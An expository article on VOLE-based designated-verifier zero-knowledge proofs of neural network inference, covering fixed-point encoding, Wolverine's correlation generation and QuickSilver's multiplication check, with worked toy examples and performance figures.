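# Designated-verifier zero-knowledge proofs of neural network inference based on vector oblivious linear evaluation

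## What is being proved, and to whom

A zero-knowledge proof of neural network inference lets a model's owner (the prover) convince someone else (the verifier) that a given output came from a particular network, without revealing the network's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the network behaves. Some of these proofs convince anyone who reads them, but a designated-verifier proof convinces only the verifier who holds a particular secret, and it usually takes less computation to produce. One family of designated-verifier proofs uses vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE), a two-party method that gives the prover and the verifier random numbers related by a simple equation.

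Demand for these proofs comes from models that their owners serve over a network, where a customer sees a model name and an answer but can't confirm from the answer that the name is right. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) lists changes a provider could make unseen: routing requests to a smaller model when traffic is heavy, storing the weights in a less precise number format, dropping part of the context, or returning a cached answer to a similar question. Each saves the provider money. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited third-party services that resell access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's replies to crafted queries with the replies of known models. On one medical benchmark, what the sellers called Gemini-2.5-flash was about 37% accurate, compared with about 84% for the model at Google's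 own interface.

Fingerprints give only statistical evidence, though. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with some other model as support for a suspicion, not as proof, and a service that passes the check one week may switch models the next. A cryptographic proof covers a single answer and leaves much less doubt about it.

### What the proof guarantees

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. The client sends an input x to a provider, who holds a network f with weights θ. The provider returns a prediction ŷ and a proof that f_θ(x) − ŷ = 0. Both sides know x and ŷ. The witness, which is the secret data the proof is about, includes the weights and the network's intermediate values. If the input is private to the prover, it is also part of the witness.

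Proving that equation alone is nearly worthless, because a provider who can choose θ freely can satisfy it for any answer, for instance by setting the last layer's weights to zero and its constant term to the desired output. The provider therefore has to commit to the weights by handing over, in advance, a value that fixes them without revealing them. The claim then becomes that the committed weights, applied to this input, give this output. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives the general rule that, because a valid proof certifies the relation someone encoded, that relation must bind the model, the input and the computation.

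A zero-knowledge proof must be complete and sound as well as zero-knowledge. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement succeeds. Soundness means that a prover with a false statement fails, except with a tiny probability called the soundness error. *QuickSilver*, a VOLE-based protocol by Yang, Sarkar and colleagues, uses parameters that hold this error to roughly 2^−40, about one in a trillion, for arithmetic on large numbers. It also gives the stronger guarantee that the prover knows a valid witness, not merely that one exists.

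Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The formal definition uses a simulator, a program that never sees the witness, which includes the weights, but produces a conversation that the verifier cannot tell from a real one. Since the simulator can do this without the weights, a real conversation does not leak them.

The zero-knowledge guarantee covers the proof but not the outputs, so a customer who collects thousands of outputs can still learn whatever they reveal about the network. In protocols like QuickSilver, both parties also work through a public circuit (a list of additions and multiplications), so the verifier knows the network's layers and their sizes, though not the numbers in them.

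A proof of inference also doesn't show that the model performs well. A hospital supplier could prove that its committed network produced a particular reading of a scan, even if that reading was wrong. Peng and colleagues treat verifiable testing, where a provider proves a reported accuracy on a declared test set, and verifiable training as separate tasks with separate proofs. If a regulator wants to know that the network now answering customers is the one that passed an evaluation, someone has to tie the evaluation to the same commitment as the inference proofs.

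The model in the proof can also differ from the model on the server, because production servers compute in floating point while most proof systems work on whole numbers. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a test of FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. Of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference, none matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. These mismatches are not a sign of cheating, but they mean that a provider who wants exact proofs has to serve the whole-number version. Song's design, a separate project despite its name, instead checks the floating-point computation within a tolerance, which gives a looser guarantee. At its default thresholds, a provider could skip just under half of the committed computation on every response and still pass.

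### Turning a network into arithmetic

VOLE-based proofs work in a finite field. For a prime p, this is the set of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, with addition and multiplication that wrap around at p. Weights and activations are real numbers, so they must be encoded as field elements. *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same fixed-point encoding as earlier systems, which multiplies the real number by 2^s, rounds down to a whole number and reduces modulo p. The scale s is the number of bits kept after the binary point. The paper's experiments use s = 12 and p = 2^61 − 1, so the smallest step between two representable numbers is 1/4096. Negative numbers take the upper half of the field, with −a stored as p − a.

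For example, 0.75 becomes 3072, and −0.5 becomes −2048, which the field stores as p − 2048 = 2,305,843,009,213,691,903. Their product in the field stands for −6,291,456, which is −0.375 with 24 fractional bits instead of 12. Each further multiplication adds another 12 fractional bits. The field has room for signed whole numbers up to about 2^60, so four multiplications in a row without rescaling would leave no room for values larger than 1. The computation therefore has to drop the extra bits along the way, a step called truncation.

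Linear layers suit this arithmetic well because each output of a matrix product or convolution is a sum of weights times inputs, and a field provides addition and multiplication. The prover can add up an entire row at 24 fractional bits, where values up to about 69 billion still fit, and truncate once at the end.

Non-linear layers are harder to prove. ReLU, the simplest common activation function, returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, but a finite field has no order that respects its arithmetic. The code for −0.5 above is far larger than the code for 0.75, and recognizing it as negative requires checking whether it lies above p/2. No short formula of additions and multiplications does that, so the prover has to break the number into bits or smaller digits and prove that it did so correctly. Truncation needs the same treatment because it discards low bits, so even a linear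 layer normally ends in a non-linear step. Softmax, GELU and normalization are harder still because they need exponentials, divisions or square roots.

Proving effort is usually measured in multiplication gates, where one gate is one multiplication (or one AND, for bits) in the computation being proved. Hao and colleagues report that a single exponential, division or reciprocal square root took roughly 3,000 to 11,000 gates in Mystique, an earlier VOLE-based system that converted numbers to bits. They also report that non-linear functions took about eight minutes of one Mystique proof for the image classifier ResNet-101, more than 80% of the total time. Fixed-point numbers are also slightly less accurate than floating point. Hao and colleagues consider the loss negligible for machine learning but warn that it may matter elsewhere.

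### Committing a value with a VOLE correlation

Before proving anything about weights and activations, the prover must commit to them. A VOLE correlation does this with one equation in the field:

k = m + Δ·x

The prover holds x and m. The verifier holds k and Δ. The number Δ is the verifier's global key, which stays the same in every correlation of a session, while x, m and k are fresh each time. The word "vector" refers to the long list of correlations that share one Δ, and "oblivious" to the fact that the prover learns nothing about Δ or k and the verifier learns nothing about x or m. Protocols such as Wolverine generate millions of these correlations with little communication. (Hao and colleagues put the two parties' numbers on opposite sides of the equation, which changes nothing of substance.)

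As a toy example modulo 101, let Δ = 7, x = 3 and m = 10, so that k = m + Δx = 10 + 21 = 31. The prover holds (x, m) = (3, 10) and the verifier holds (k, Δ) = (31, 7).

The value x is hidden from the verifier because every candidate for x has a matching m. If x were 50, then m would be 85, since 85 + 350 = 435, which is 31 modulo 101. Because m is uniformly random, the verifier has no reason to prefer 3 to 50.

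The prover also cannot change the value later. To open the commitment, the prover sends x = 3 and m = 10, and the verifier checks that 10 + 7·3 = 31. To claim 5 instead, the prover would need a number m′ with m′ + 7·5 = 31 modulo 101, and the only one is 97. A prover who could find 97 could also compute Δ by subtracting one equation from the other, which gives Δ = (m − m′)/(5 − 3) = (10 − 97)/2 = 14/2 = 7 modulo 101. A false opening is therefore as hard as guessing the verifier's key. In the toy field, a guess succeeds once in 101 tries, which is too often to be secure, but with p = 2^61 − 1 the probability is about one in 2.3 billion billion. When the committed values are single bits, the parties keep x as a bit and draw Δ, m and k from a much larger field, because otherwise the prover could guess the key half the time.

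Additions need no communication. Suppose the prover has also committed to 5 with m = 20, so the verifier's key is 20 + 35 = 55. The prover adds the two values to get 8 and the two m's to get 30. The verifier adds its keys to get 86, which equals 30 + 7·8, so the sum is now a committed value too. Multiplying by a public constant or adding a public constant also needs no communication. To add a constant, the verifier adds Δ times the constant to its key. The same approach fails for the product of two committed values, because multiplying two keys introduces a Δ² term. The prover instead commits to the product separately and proves it correct using the check in QuickSilver.

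So far the committed values are random, but a proof needs commitments to particular weights. The prover turns a random commitment into a commitment to a chosen weight by sending a correction value. Suppose it wants to commit to 45 and has the random committed value 3 from above. It sends the difference, 45 − 3 = 42. The verifier replaces its key 31 with 31 + 7·42 = 325, which is 22 modulo 101. The prover keeps m = 10 and now treats the committed value as 45. The equation still holds, since 10 + 7·45 is also 325. The verifier learns nothing about 45 from seeing 42, because 3 was random and unknown to it. Each correlation can be used this way only once, because if the prover corrected the same random value to two different weights, the verifier could subtract the two correction values and learn the difference between the weights.

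### One message, one verifier

Whether a proof requires the two parties to exchange messages is a separate question from who can check the result. People often confuse the two, and VOLE-based proofs illustrate the difference well.

Once the correlations exist, a QuickSilver proof takes three messages. The prover sends all its correction values, the verifier replies with one random number as a challenge, and the prover answers with a few more field elements. The challenge must come after the corrections, because a prover who knew it in advance could choose errors that cancel out. The Fiat–Shamir method replaces the random challenge with a hash of the messages so far, so the prover can compute the challenge itself and send everything at once.

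A cheating prover gets only one attempt against a live verifier, but when a hash replaces the verifier, the prover can try message after message until the hash comes out favourably. Yang and colleagues therefore require a field of at least 2^128 elements in this mode for 128-bit security, compared with 2^61 for the live version.

The verifier still needs its keys and Δ to check the prover's message, and nobody else has them. The proof is a single message that convinces only the verifier, and Dittmer, Ishai and Ostrovsky call this combination designated-verifier NIZK (non-interactive zero knowledge) in *Line-Point Zero Knowledge and Its Applications*.

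The verifier can't convince an outsider by passing on its keys with the message, either. In the toy example, anyone who knows that Δ = 7 and k = 31 can "open" the commitment to 50 by writing down 85, with no help from the prover, so an outsider who receives such a record cannot tell whether the prover or the verifier made it. If the prover learns Δ before the proof is finished, it can forge any opening.

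Fiat–Shamir produces a publicly verifiable proof, one that anyone can check from public data, only if the verifier holds no secret. A protocol is called public-coin if the verifier contributes only random numbers that it announces openly. *Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge and Post-Quantum Signatures From VOLE-in-the-Head*, by Baum, Braun and colleagues, shows how to turn VOLE-based designated-verifier protocols into public-coin ones, so that Fiat–Shamir can make their proofs publicly verifiable.

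The better-known route to public verification is the succinct argument, a short proof that takes much less time to check than the computation takes to run. The most familiar kind is the zk-SNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), and FlashProve is one. Anyone with the model's published fingerprint, the question and the answer can check its proofs, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports figures for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. The prover needs about 72 to 94 times as much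 GPU time as a standard serving system running the same model.

A VOLE-based verifier has no such shortcut. In the basic protocols, it works through the whole computation gate by gate with its keys, and the messages it receives grow with the size of the network. Yang and colleagues saw the two kinds of proof as complementary, with theirs suited to proving large statements to a small number of verifiers and succinct arguments suited to proving medium-sized statements to a potentially unlimited number.

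## Wolverine: making the random correlations cheap

Each VOLE correlation can commit the prover to only one chosen value, so a large proof needs many correlations. *Wolverine* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is a proof system that uses seven correlations for every AND gate and four for every multiplication in a large field. Hao and colleagues counted at least 3,000 gates per exponential in Mystique. At Wolverine's rate for AND gates, a million exponentials would use at least 21 billion correlations.

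The older ways of making correlations send data for each one. In one method, the verifier encrypts Δ with a scheme that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The prover picks x and m, computes an encryption of m + Δ·x without seeing Δ, and returns it for the verifier to decrypt as k. Another method uses oblivious transfer, in which one party offers two messages and the other receives the one it chooses, without seeing the other message or revealing its choice. This takes one transfer for each bit of the committed number, and every transfer carries a full-length number. *MozZ2karella* (Baum, Braun and colleagues), which adapts Wolverine's method to ordinary computer integers, points out that the traffic therefore grows with the square of the number's length. For 61-bit numbers it comes to at least 61 × 61 = 3,721 bits per correlation. A billion multiplications would need four billion correlations,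 or nearly 2 terabytes of messages before the proof began.

### Growing a long batch from a short one

Boyle, Couteau and colleagues (2018) showed in *Compressing Vector OLE* that two parties can expand a pair of short, related seeds into a long batch of correlations without further communication. The method's security depends on the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption. Wolverine follows the same approach, and its first author describes the steps in *Realizing VOLE*.

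Suppose the parties want N correlations. They first make a much smaller number, h, by an older method, which commits the prover to a short random vector u. They then make N special correlations whose committed values are almost all zero, with something else in only t random positions. This mostly-zero vector e is the noise. Both sets use the same Δ. Finally, each party multiplies its share of the short batch by a public matrix A, with N rows and h columns, and adds its share of the noise:

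x = A·u + e

m = A·m_u + m_e

k = A·k_u + k_e

The prover computes x and m, and the verifier computes k. Multiplying by the matrix only scales and adds committed values, which requires no communication and preserves the relation k = m + Δ·x in every row of the result.

This example continues the earlier one modulo 101, with Δ = 7. Suppose the short batch commits the prover to 3 and 5, with m values of 10 and 20 and keys of 31 and 55. If one row of A is (2, 1), the prover computes 2·3 + 5 = 11 and 2·10 + 20 = 40, while the verifier computes 2·31 + 55 = 117, which is 16 modulo 101. Suppose the noise in this row is 9, with an m of 4 and a key of 4 + 7·9 = 67. After adding the noise, the prover holds x = 20 and m = 44, and the verifier holds 83. The equation holds, since 44 + 7·20 = 184, which is 83 modulo 101.

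In one setting that Baum and colleagues tested, a short batch of 553,600 correlations and 2,186 noise positions gave about 10.6 million outputs, each mixing ten entries of the short batch. The parties set aside about 5% of the outputs to start the next round, so they need the less efficient older method only once.

### Hiding the noise in a tree of seeds

The prover has to hold its share of the noise without revealing to the verifier where the non-zero entries are. Wolverine splits the N positions into t equal blocks and puts one non-zero entry in each, a pattern called regular noise.

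For each block, the verifier picks a random seed and expands it into a binary tree, using a pseudorandom generator to stretch each seed into two new ones. The leaves of the tree are the verifier's keys for that block. Wherever the noise is zero, the equation k = m + Δ·x reduces to k = m, so the prover should hold the same leaf as the verifier. At the noisy position, the prover should hold a different value. The prover therefore needs every leaf except the one at the noisy position, and the verifier must not learn which leaf that is.

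Weng, in *Realizing SPVOLE*, works through a tree with eight leaves, numbered 0 to 7, where the prover has chosen position 5 for the noise. At each level the verifier offers two messages by oblivious transfer, the sum of all the left-hand seeds and the sum of all the right-hand seeds:

1. At the top level there is one seed on each side. The prover takes the left one and expands it into leaves 0 to 3.
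2. At the next level it takes the sum of the two right-hand seeds. It already knows one of them, so it subtracts that and gets the seed above leaves 6 and 7.
3. At the bottom it takes the sum of the even-numbered leaves, subtracts leaves 0, 2 and 6, and gets leaf 4.

The prover now has the other seven leaves but none of the seeds above leaf 5, so leaf 5 looks random to it. The verifier then sends the sum of all eight leaves minus Δ. The prover subtracts the seven leaves it knows and gets leaf 5 minus Δ, which is the correct value of m for a noise entry of 1. Δ stays hidden because the prover doesn't know leaf 5. In large fields the noise entry is a random number instead of 1, and the parties use up one correlation from the short batch to put the matching multiple of Δ into the verifier's last message.

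Eight leaves take three transfers, and doubling the size of a block adds just one more. Communication therefore grows as t·log(N/t), more slowly than the number of correlations, N. With 64-bit numbers, Baum and colleagues measured 1.39 bits per correlation in a batch of 10 million and 0.95 bits in a batch of 100 million, or about 1.7 MB and 12 MB in total. They also cite Wolverine's published timing of 85 nanoseconds per correlation with five threads, which was the same at 100 Mbit/s and 1 Gbit/s, so the processor limited the speed at those bandwidths.

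### What LPN assumes

The LPN assumption is that someone who sees A and x = A·u + e, but not u or e, cannot feasibly tell x from uniformly random numbers. The proof needs this because a verifier who could predict the random committed values could recover the weights from the correction values.

Without the noise, anyone who learned h entries of x could usually solve for u by Gaussian elimination and then compute the rest. Because of the noise, an attacker has to find h entries that the noise didn't change. In the 10.6-million setting, a random choice of 553,600 entries would miss all 2,186 noise positions with a probability of about 2^−170. Better attacks exist, but Baum and colleagues still put their parameters at 153 to 158 bits of security, meaning that the best known attack takes at least 2^153 steps. A longer output gives the attacker more entries to choose from, so with this form of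 LPN the output can grow to at most about the square of the short batch's length.

The security estimate comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *The Hardness of LPN over Any Integer Ring and Field*. They found that implementers had all reused parameters from the 2018 analysis of a 128-bit field, even when working over other fields or rings. For fields, these parameters were more cautious than necessary. For one setting with about a million outputs, the old analysis gave 80 bits of security, while Liu and colleagues estimated 101 for a 128-bit field and 97 for single bits with regular noise. They estimated only about 72 for integers modulo 2^128, because an attacker can reduce everything modulo 2 and remove about half the noise. Wolverine uses single bits and a 61-bit prime field, so that attack does not apply.

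LPN protects the prover's secrets but does not help prevent false proofs. The security proof for *MozZ2karella* relies on it only against a cheating verifier. If someone broke LPN, a verifier could recover the weights, but a prover still could not forge an opening without guessing Δ. A verifier can also store the messages and wait for a better attack, which matters to an owner whose weights will stay valuable for years.

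### Cheating during setup

The tree protocol above is safe only if both parties follow it. A dishonest verifier could offer a garbled seed on the left side of the top level. Only a prover whose noise is in the right half takes that seed, so the verifier learns which half the noise is in by seeing whether the prover later finds a mismatch and stops. This is called a selective failure attack. A verifier who located enough of the noise could remove it, solve for u and recover the weights.

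To defend against this, the parties run a consistency check after the verifier has sent its messages. They compare random combinations of their values for the whole block, which takes one comparison instead of thousands. The check cannot remove selective failure altogether, because a verifier can still cheat in a way that goes undetected for some noise positions. But a guess that rules out half of the possibilities passes only half the time, and a wrong guess ends the session. Baum and colleagues estimate that earlier protocols for fields leak about one bit on average across the whole noise vector. Their check for integers is weaker, since a verifier can pass it half the time while learning an exact noise position. They compensate by adding enough extra noise to keep the problem hard even if 40 positions leak.

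A dishonest prover can try to learn Δ by sending malformed values during the check. These values pass only if the prover has guessed Δ correctly, and a wrong guess makes the verifier stop. The verifier chooses Δ, and a careless choice harms only the verifier, because the prover's secrecy does not depend on Δ being random.

### Testing multiplications by cut-and-choose

Once the prover and verifier have a supply of random correlations, the prover commits to the weights, any private inputs and the output of every multiplication gate by sending one correction value for each. Additions need no messages, so by the end of the circuit every value in the computation is committed.

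So far, the prover could commit to 16 as the product of 3 and 5 without being caught. Wolverine tests each product against helper triples, each consisting of committed random numbers a and b and their product c. For a gate x·y = z, the prover opens the differences f = x − a and g = y − b, which reveal nothing about x and y because a and b are random. Both parties then compute a commitment to z − c − g·a − f·b − f·g, and the prover shows that the committed value is zero. For the gate 3·5 = 15 and the helper 8·2 = 16, the differences are −5 and 3, and the result is 15 − 16 − 24 + 10 + 15 = 0. If the prover had committed to 16 instead of 15, the result would be 1.

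This comparison misses an error only if the helper's product is wrong by the same amount. This is a serious weakness with single bits, since a bit can be wrong in only one way. Wolverine addresses it with cut-and-choose. The prover commits to B helpers for every gate, plus some spares. The verifier checks a random sample of the helpers, rejects the proof if any of them is wrong, and shuffles the rest into buckets of B, one per gate. It then compares each gate with every helper in its bucket.

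A false gate goes undetected only if all the helpers in its bucket are wrong, and the prover had to commit to the helpers before the shuffle. With a billion gates and one helper each, a single bad helper would land in the false gate's bucket with probability one in a billion, or about 2^−30, which is too high for a target of 2^−40. With two helpers per gate, two bad helpers would both land in that bucket with probability about one in 2 × 10^18.

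Each helper requires sending three field elements, one to commit to c and two for the opened differences, and the gate's own output requires one more. The first version of the paper, *Fast, Scalable, and Communication-Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits*, gives the total as 3B + 1 elements per gate, where B is the number of helpers. With two helpers, this is the seven elements per AND gate that Yang and colleagues list for Wolverine. A cheating prover is less likely to get past the shuffle in a bigger circuit, so bigger circuits need fewer helpers per gate. By Yang and colleagues' formula, a circuit of only a thousand gates would need about 13 elements per gate.

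In a large field, one helper is enough. The verifier multiplies the gate's equation by a random number before the comparison, so two errors cancel for only one choice of that number. This reduces communication to four elements per multiplication. Wolverine can also use only two, but Yang and colleagues say that version needs much more computation. Six of the seven elements sent for an AND gate are used for checking, and QuickSilver later removed them with a different check.

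### Memory and speed

Most succinct arguments of the time needed memory proportional to the size of the circuit. Wolverine's parties go through the circuit in order and keep only the committed values that later gates still need. They also generate correlations in batches and discard them after use. They can run the multiplication test in batches too, because by the formula above two helpers per gate are enough for a batch of a million AND gates. For a neural network, the prover can load one layer's weights, prove that layer and move on to the next. Weng and colleagues proved circuits with billions of gates in 400 MB of memory.

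The saving does not apply when the verifier wants to check a second answer against the same committed weights, as it might in an audit, because it then has to keep its key for every weight. With 61-bit numbers, the keys for a billion weights take about 8 GB, which can be stored on disk.

Yang and colleagues report that Wolverine handles 1.25 million AND gates or 0.66 million multiplications per second on one thread with unlimited bandwidth. With five threads and a 200 Mbit/s network, Weng and colleagues report 0.45 microseconds per AND gate, or 2.2 million per second, but 1.6 microseconds per multiplication, which is no faster than on one thread. Bandwidth accounts for most of the difference. Each multiplication sends four 61-bit elements, or 244 bits, which takes 1.2 microseconds at that speed, while an AND gate needs only about 9 bits. Earlier methods with comparably small memory needed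 at least 128 bits per AND gate.

Those rates are good for Boolean circuits but slow for matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes about a billion multiplications, so proving it gate by gate at Wolverine's single-thread speed would take about 25 minutes and send more than 30 GB of messages. Making the four correlations for a multiplication uses only about 6 of the 250 bits sent, so almost all of the traffic comes from committing to products and checking them.

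## QuickSilver: one field element for each multiplication

QuickSilver checks multiplications without Wolverine's helper triples. The verifier multiplies its own keys together, and the result fits a simple equation only if the committed product is right. The prover sends one correction value per multiplication to commit to the product, then a few more numbers for the whole circuit.

### Multiplying the keys

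Suppose a gate has inputs x and y and output z, and the prover has committed to all three. The parties then hold three correlations with the same Δ:

k_x = m_x + Δ·x

k_y = m_y + Δ·y

k_z = m_z + Δ·z

The verifier wants to know whether z = x·y. It cannot see x, y or z, but it has the keys and Δ, so it can compute

B = k_x·k_y − k_z·Δ

Substituting the three equations above and collecting the powers of Δ gives

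B = m_x·m_y + (x·m_y + y·m_x − m_z)·Δ + (x·y − z)·Δ²

The number multiplying Δ² is x·y − z, which is zero exactly when the product is right. In that case only two terms are left:

B = A0 + A1·Δ, with A0 = m_x·m_y and A1 = x·m_y + y·m_x − m_z

The prover holds every number in A0 and A1, so it can compute both. The verifier holds B and Δ. The relation has the same form as a VOLE correlation, with A1 as the committed value, so the prover can answer the way it opens a commitment. It sends A0 and A1, and the verifier checks that they give B.

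For example, in the field modulo 101 with Δ = 7, the prover commits to 3, 5 and 15 with m values of 10, 20 and 40. The keys are 31, 55 and 40 + 105 = 145 ≡ 44. The verifier computes 31·55 − 44·7 = 1,397 ≡ 84. The prover computes A0 = 10·20 = 200 ≡ 99 and A1 = 3·20 + 5·10 − 40 = 70. Then A0 + A1·Δ = 99 + 70·7 = 589 ≡ 84, which matches the verifier's value.

Suppose the prover commits to 16 instead of 15, with the same m of 40. The third key becomes 40 + 112 = 152, which reduces to 51, and the verifier gets 31·55 − 51·7 = 1,348, which reduces to 35. The prover's A0 and A1 have not changed and still give 84. The two sides differ by 49, which is Δ².

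A dishonest prover can send values other than the A0 and A1 it computed, but it has to choose them without knowing Δ. The pair (37, 43) passes when Δ = 7, because 37 + 43·7 = 338, which is 35 mod 101. The difference between the two sides of the check is a quadratic in Δ, which has at most two roots. For this pair the roots are 7 and 20, so the check fails for the other 99 keys. Cheating on one gate therefore succeeds with probability at most 2/101 in the toy field, and about 2^−60 when p = 2^61 − 1.

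### Line-point zero knowledge

Dittmer and colleagues introduced this way of checking products in VOLE-based proofs, and they call their method line-point zero knowledge. They treat each committed value x as the slope of a line, m + x·t, with intercept m. The prover knows the whole line, while the verifier knows only its value at t = Δ. Because m is random, that value reveals nothing about x.

Multiplying the lines for x and y gives a parabola whose t² coefficient is x·y. If z = x·y, the prover can subtract t times the line for z to cancel the t² term, leaving a straight line. The verifier can do the same arithmetic on its own numbers, since it only needs the values at Δ. *ZK Proofs From VOLE and VOLE-in-the-Head* (Baum and Scholl, 2024) explains QuickSilver in the same terms and traces the multiplication step back to Catalano and Fiore's 2013 work on authentication codes that support arithmetic.

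Dittmer and colleagues gave two versions. In the first, the prover also commits to A1 for each gate, so only the constant A0 is left. The verifier multiplies together the constants for a group of gates and compares the result with a single number from the prover. This takes slightly more than two elements per multiplication and requires no challenge from the verifier. They count fewer than four times as many field multiplications for the prover as evaluating the circuit in the clear, and fewer than five times as many for the verifier, not including the work of making the correlations. The second version combines the gates with a hash function and takes about one element per multiplication.

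They also proved that, whatever line a prover submits, the verifier either accepts it for every possible Δ or rejects it for nearly all of them. A prover who learns whether its proof passed therefore learns almost nothing about Δ, so a verifier who checks many answers from one provider can keep the same key for the next proof.

Line-point zero knowledge works only in large fields, and it had no implementation. Yang and colleagues addressed both problems with QuickSilver. For Boolean circuits, QuickSilver takes Δ from a larger field, as Wolverine does, and does the arithmetic of the check in that field, which has 2^128 elements. The correction value for an AND gate is still one bit. For a circuit over any field, QuickSilver uses one correlation and one element of the circuit's field for each multiplication. The messages still grow with the circuit, and Li, Xing and colleagues (2025) have since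 studied how far they can be shortened in *Succinct Line-Point Zero-Knowledge Arguments from Homomorphic Secret Sharing*.

### One check for the whole circuit

If the prover sent A0 and A1 for every gate, communication would go back up to three field elements per multiplication. QuickSilver instead combines the equations for all the gates into one. After the prover has committed to every product, the verifier sends a random field element χ. Both parties multiply the first gate's equation by χ, the second by χ², the third by χ³, and so on, and add the results. The sum has the same form, B = A0 + A1·Δ, so the prover sends only two numbers for this check, even if the circuit has a billion gates.

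The random multipliers make it unlikely that errors in different gates cancel. If the first product is off by 1 and the second by 2, the errors cancel in the toy field when χ + 2χ² = 0, which is true for χ = 0 and χ = 50. A prover who knew that χ would be 50 could choose those two errors and pass. With t gates, the weighted sum of the errors is a polynomial of degree t in χ, which has at most t roots, so a random χ is a root with probability at most t divided by the size of the field.

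The prover masks the two numbers because they would otherwise leak information about x and y. In the single-gate example, the verifier would learn from A0 = 99 that m_x·m_y = 99. Since each m equals its key minus 7 times the committed value, only 100 of the 10,201 possible pairs (x, y) would remain. The parties therefore set aside one extra random correlation for the whole proof, B* = A0* + A1*·Δ. The prover adds A0* and A1* to its two totals, and the verifier adds B* to its own. If A0* = 5 and A1* = 60, then B* = 425 ≡ 21 (mod 101). The prover sends 99 + 5 ≡ 3 and 70 + 60 ≡ 29. The verifier checks that 3 + 29·7 and 84 + 21 are equal modulo 101, and both are 4.

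When the circuit works on bits, the mask must cover 128-bit totals, so the parties pack 128 single-bit correlations into one large correlation. This overhead is fixed for the whole proof, regardless of the number of multiplications.

The mask lets us prove that the verifier learns nothing. A simulator that knows Δ and the verifier's masked total, here 4, can pick the second number at random and solve for the first. If it picks 50, the first number is 58, because 58 + 50 · 7 = 408, which equals 4 in the field. The resulting pair has the same distribution as an honest prover's answer.

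At the end of the circuit, the prover opens the output by sending the output's m, and the verifier compares this m with its own key. To fake the output, the prover would have to guess Δ.

### How often a false proof passes

Adding up these chances gives the soundness error in Yang and colleagues' theorem. For a circuit with t multiplication gates it is at most

(t + 3) / p^r

where p is the size of the field the circuit uses and p^r is the size of the field Δ comes from. The t covers errors that cancel under χ, two of the remaining three cover the roots of the quadratic, and the last covers a forged output.

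For Boolean circuits, p is 2 and r is 128, so 300 million gates give an error of about 2^−100. In the 61-bit field, r is 1 and the same number of gates gives an error of about 2^−33, or one in 7.7 billion. This misses the paper's target of 2^−40, as would any circuit over this field with more than about two million multiplications.

Yang and colleagues fix this by replacing the powers of χ with independent random coefficients, one for each gate. The verifier sends a short random seed, and both parties use a hash function to expand it into the coefficients. Any fixed set of errors then cancels with probability only 1/p, however many gates there are. The bound on the soundness error falls to 4/p, about 2^−59, plus the small chance that the prover guesses the seed. They introduce this variant mainly for speed, because computing long runs of powers in the 61-bit field is slow. Soundness now depends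 on the hash function behaving like a random one, an assumption the version with powers does not need once the correlations exist.

Checking the circuit in batches also lowers the error, since a false product must pass the check on its own batch. With a million multiplications per batch, even the version with powers keeps the error near 2^−41. Batches also save memory, because until a challenge arrives, both parties must be able to reproduce their numbers for every gate it will cover.

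### Sending the proof in one message

The parties can generate the random correlations in a preprocessing phase, before they know the circuit or the witness. Preprocessing requires interaction, but the online phase, in which the prover commits to the actual values and the parties run the check, can be a single message. The verifier contributes only χ online, and with Fiat–Shamir the prover computes χ itself by hashing its correction values.

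Hashing lets the prover search for a favourable χ, though it does not help the prover guess Δ. If the challenges are powers of a single χ and there are 300 million gates in the 61-bit field, as many as one χ in 7.7 billion could hide a false product. An ordinary computer can try that many hashes, for example by changing one correction value and rehashing the end of the message each time.

Boolean circuits already use the field of 2^128 elements that this mode requires, so one-message proofs add no overhead for them. A circuit over the 61-bit field would need an extension with r = 3, because r = 2 gives only about 2^122 elements. Correction values would stay at 61 bits, but every m and every key would be three times as long, and the check would require arithmetic in the larger field.

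### Gate rates

Yang and colleagues tested their implementation on two Amazon servers with four processor cores each, using circuits of 300 million gates. On one thread, with a network fast enough not to limit speed, it proved 7.6 million AND gates per second or 4.8 million multiplications per second in the 61-bit field. These rates were about six times Wolverine's for AND gates and seven times Wolverine's for multiplications. According to Baum and Scholl, the QuickSilver rates include the time for making the correlations. The documentation for the code, emp-toolkit's *emp-zk*, later listed 8.6 million AND gates and 7.8 million multiplications per second on the same type of server.

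Four threads roughly doubled the rates, to 15.8 million AND gates and 8.9 million multiplications per second. Network speed limits multiplications much more than AND gates. The prover sends about one bit for each AND gate, so a 50 Mbit/s connection was enough for one thread to prove 7.5 million gates per second. For each multiplication it sends a 61-bit number, and a 100 Mbit/s connection can carry only about 1.6 million of these per second. On that connection, going from one thread to four raised the rate only from 1.2 million to 1.4 million multiplications per second.

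This lets the non-linear layers of a neural network use far fewer resources than they did in Wolverine. The million exponentials would use three billion correlations in QuickSilver, compared with at least 21 billion in Wolverine, and proving them would take about 375 MB of communication and about six and a half minutes on one thread. *JesseQ*, a 2025 successor, counts the prover's main work for each AND gate as four multiplications in the 128-bit field.

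Yang and colleagues also calculated what the proofs cost. On a cloud server with 1 GB of memory that rented for 1.9 US cents an hour, a trillion AND gates cost about $1 and a trillion multiplications about $2.50. These figures are based on the hourly price and speed of one server, so they exclude the cost of the other party's server and of the traffic, which is close to 8 terabytes for a trillion multiplications.

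### Inner products

The circuit version still uses one correction value for each multiplication. This is wasteful for a matrix product, because the layer's output depends only on sums of the individual products.

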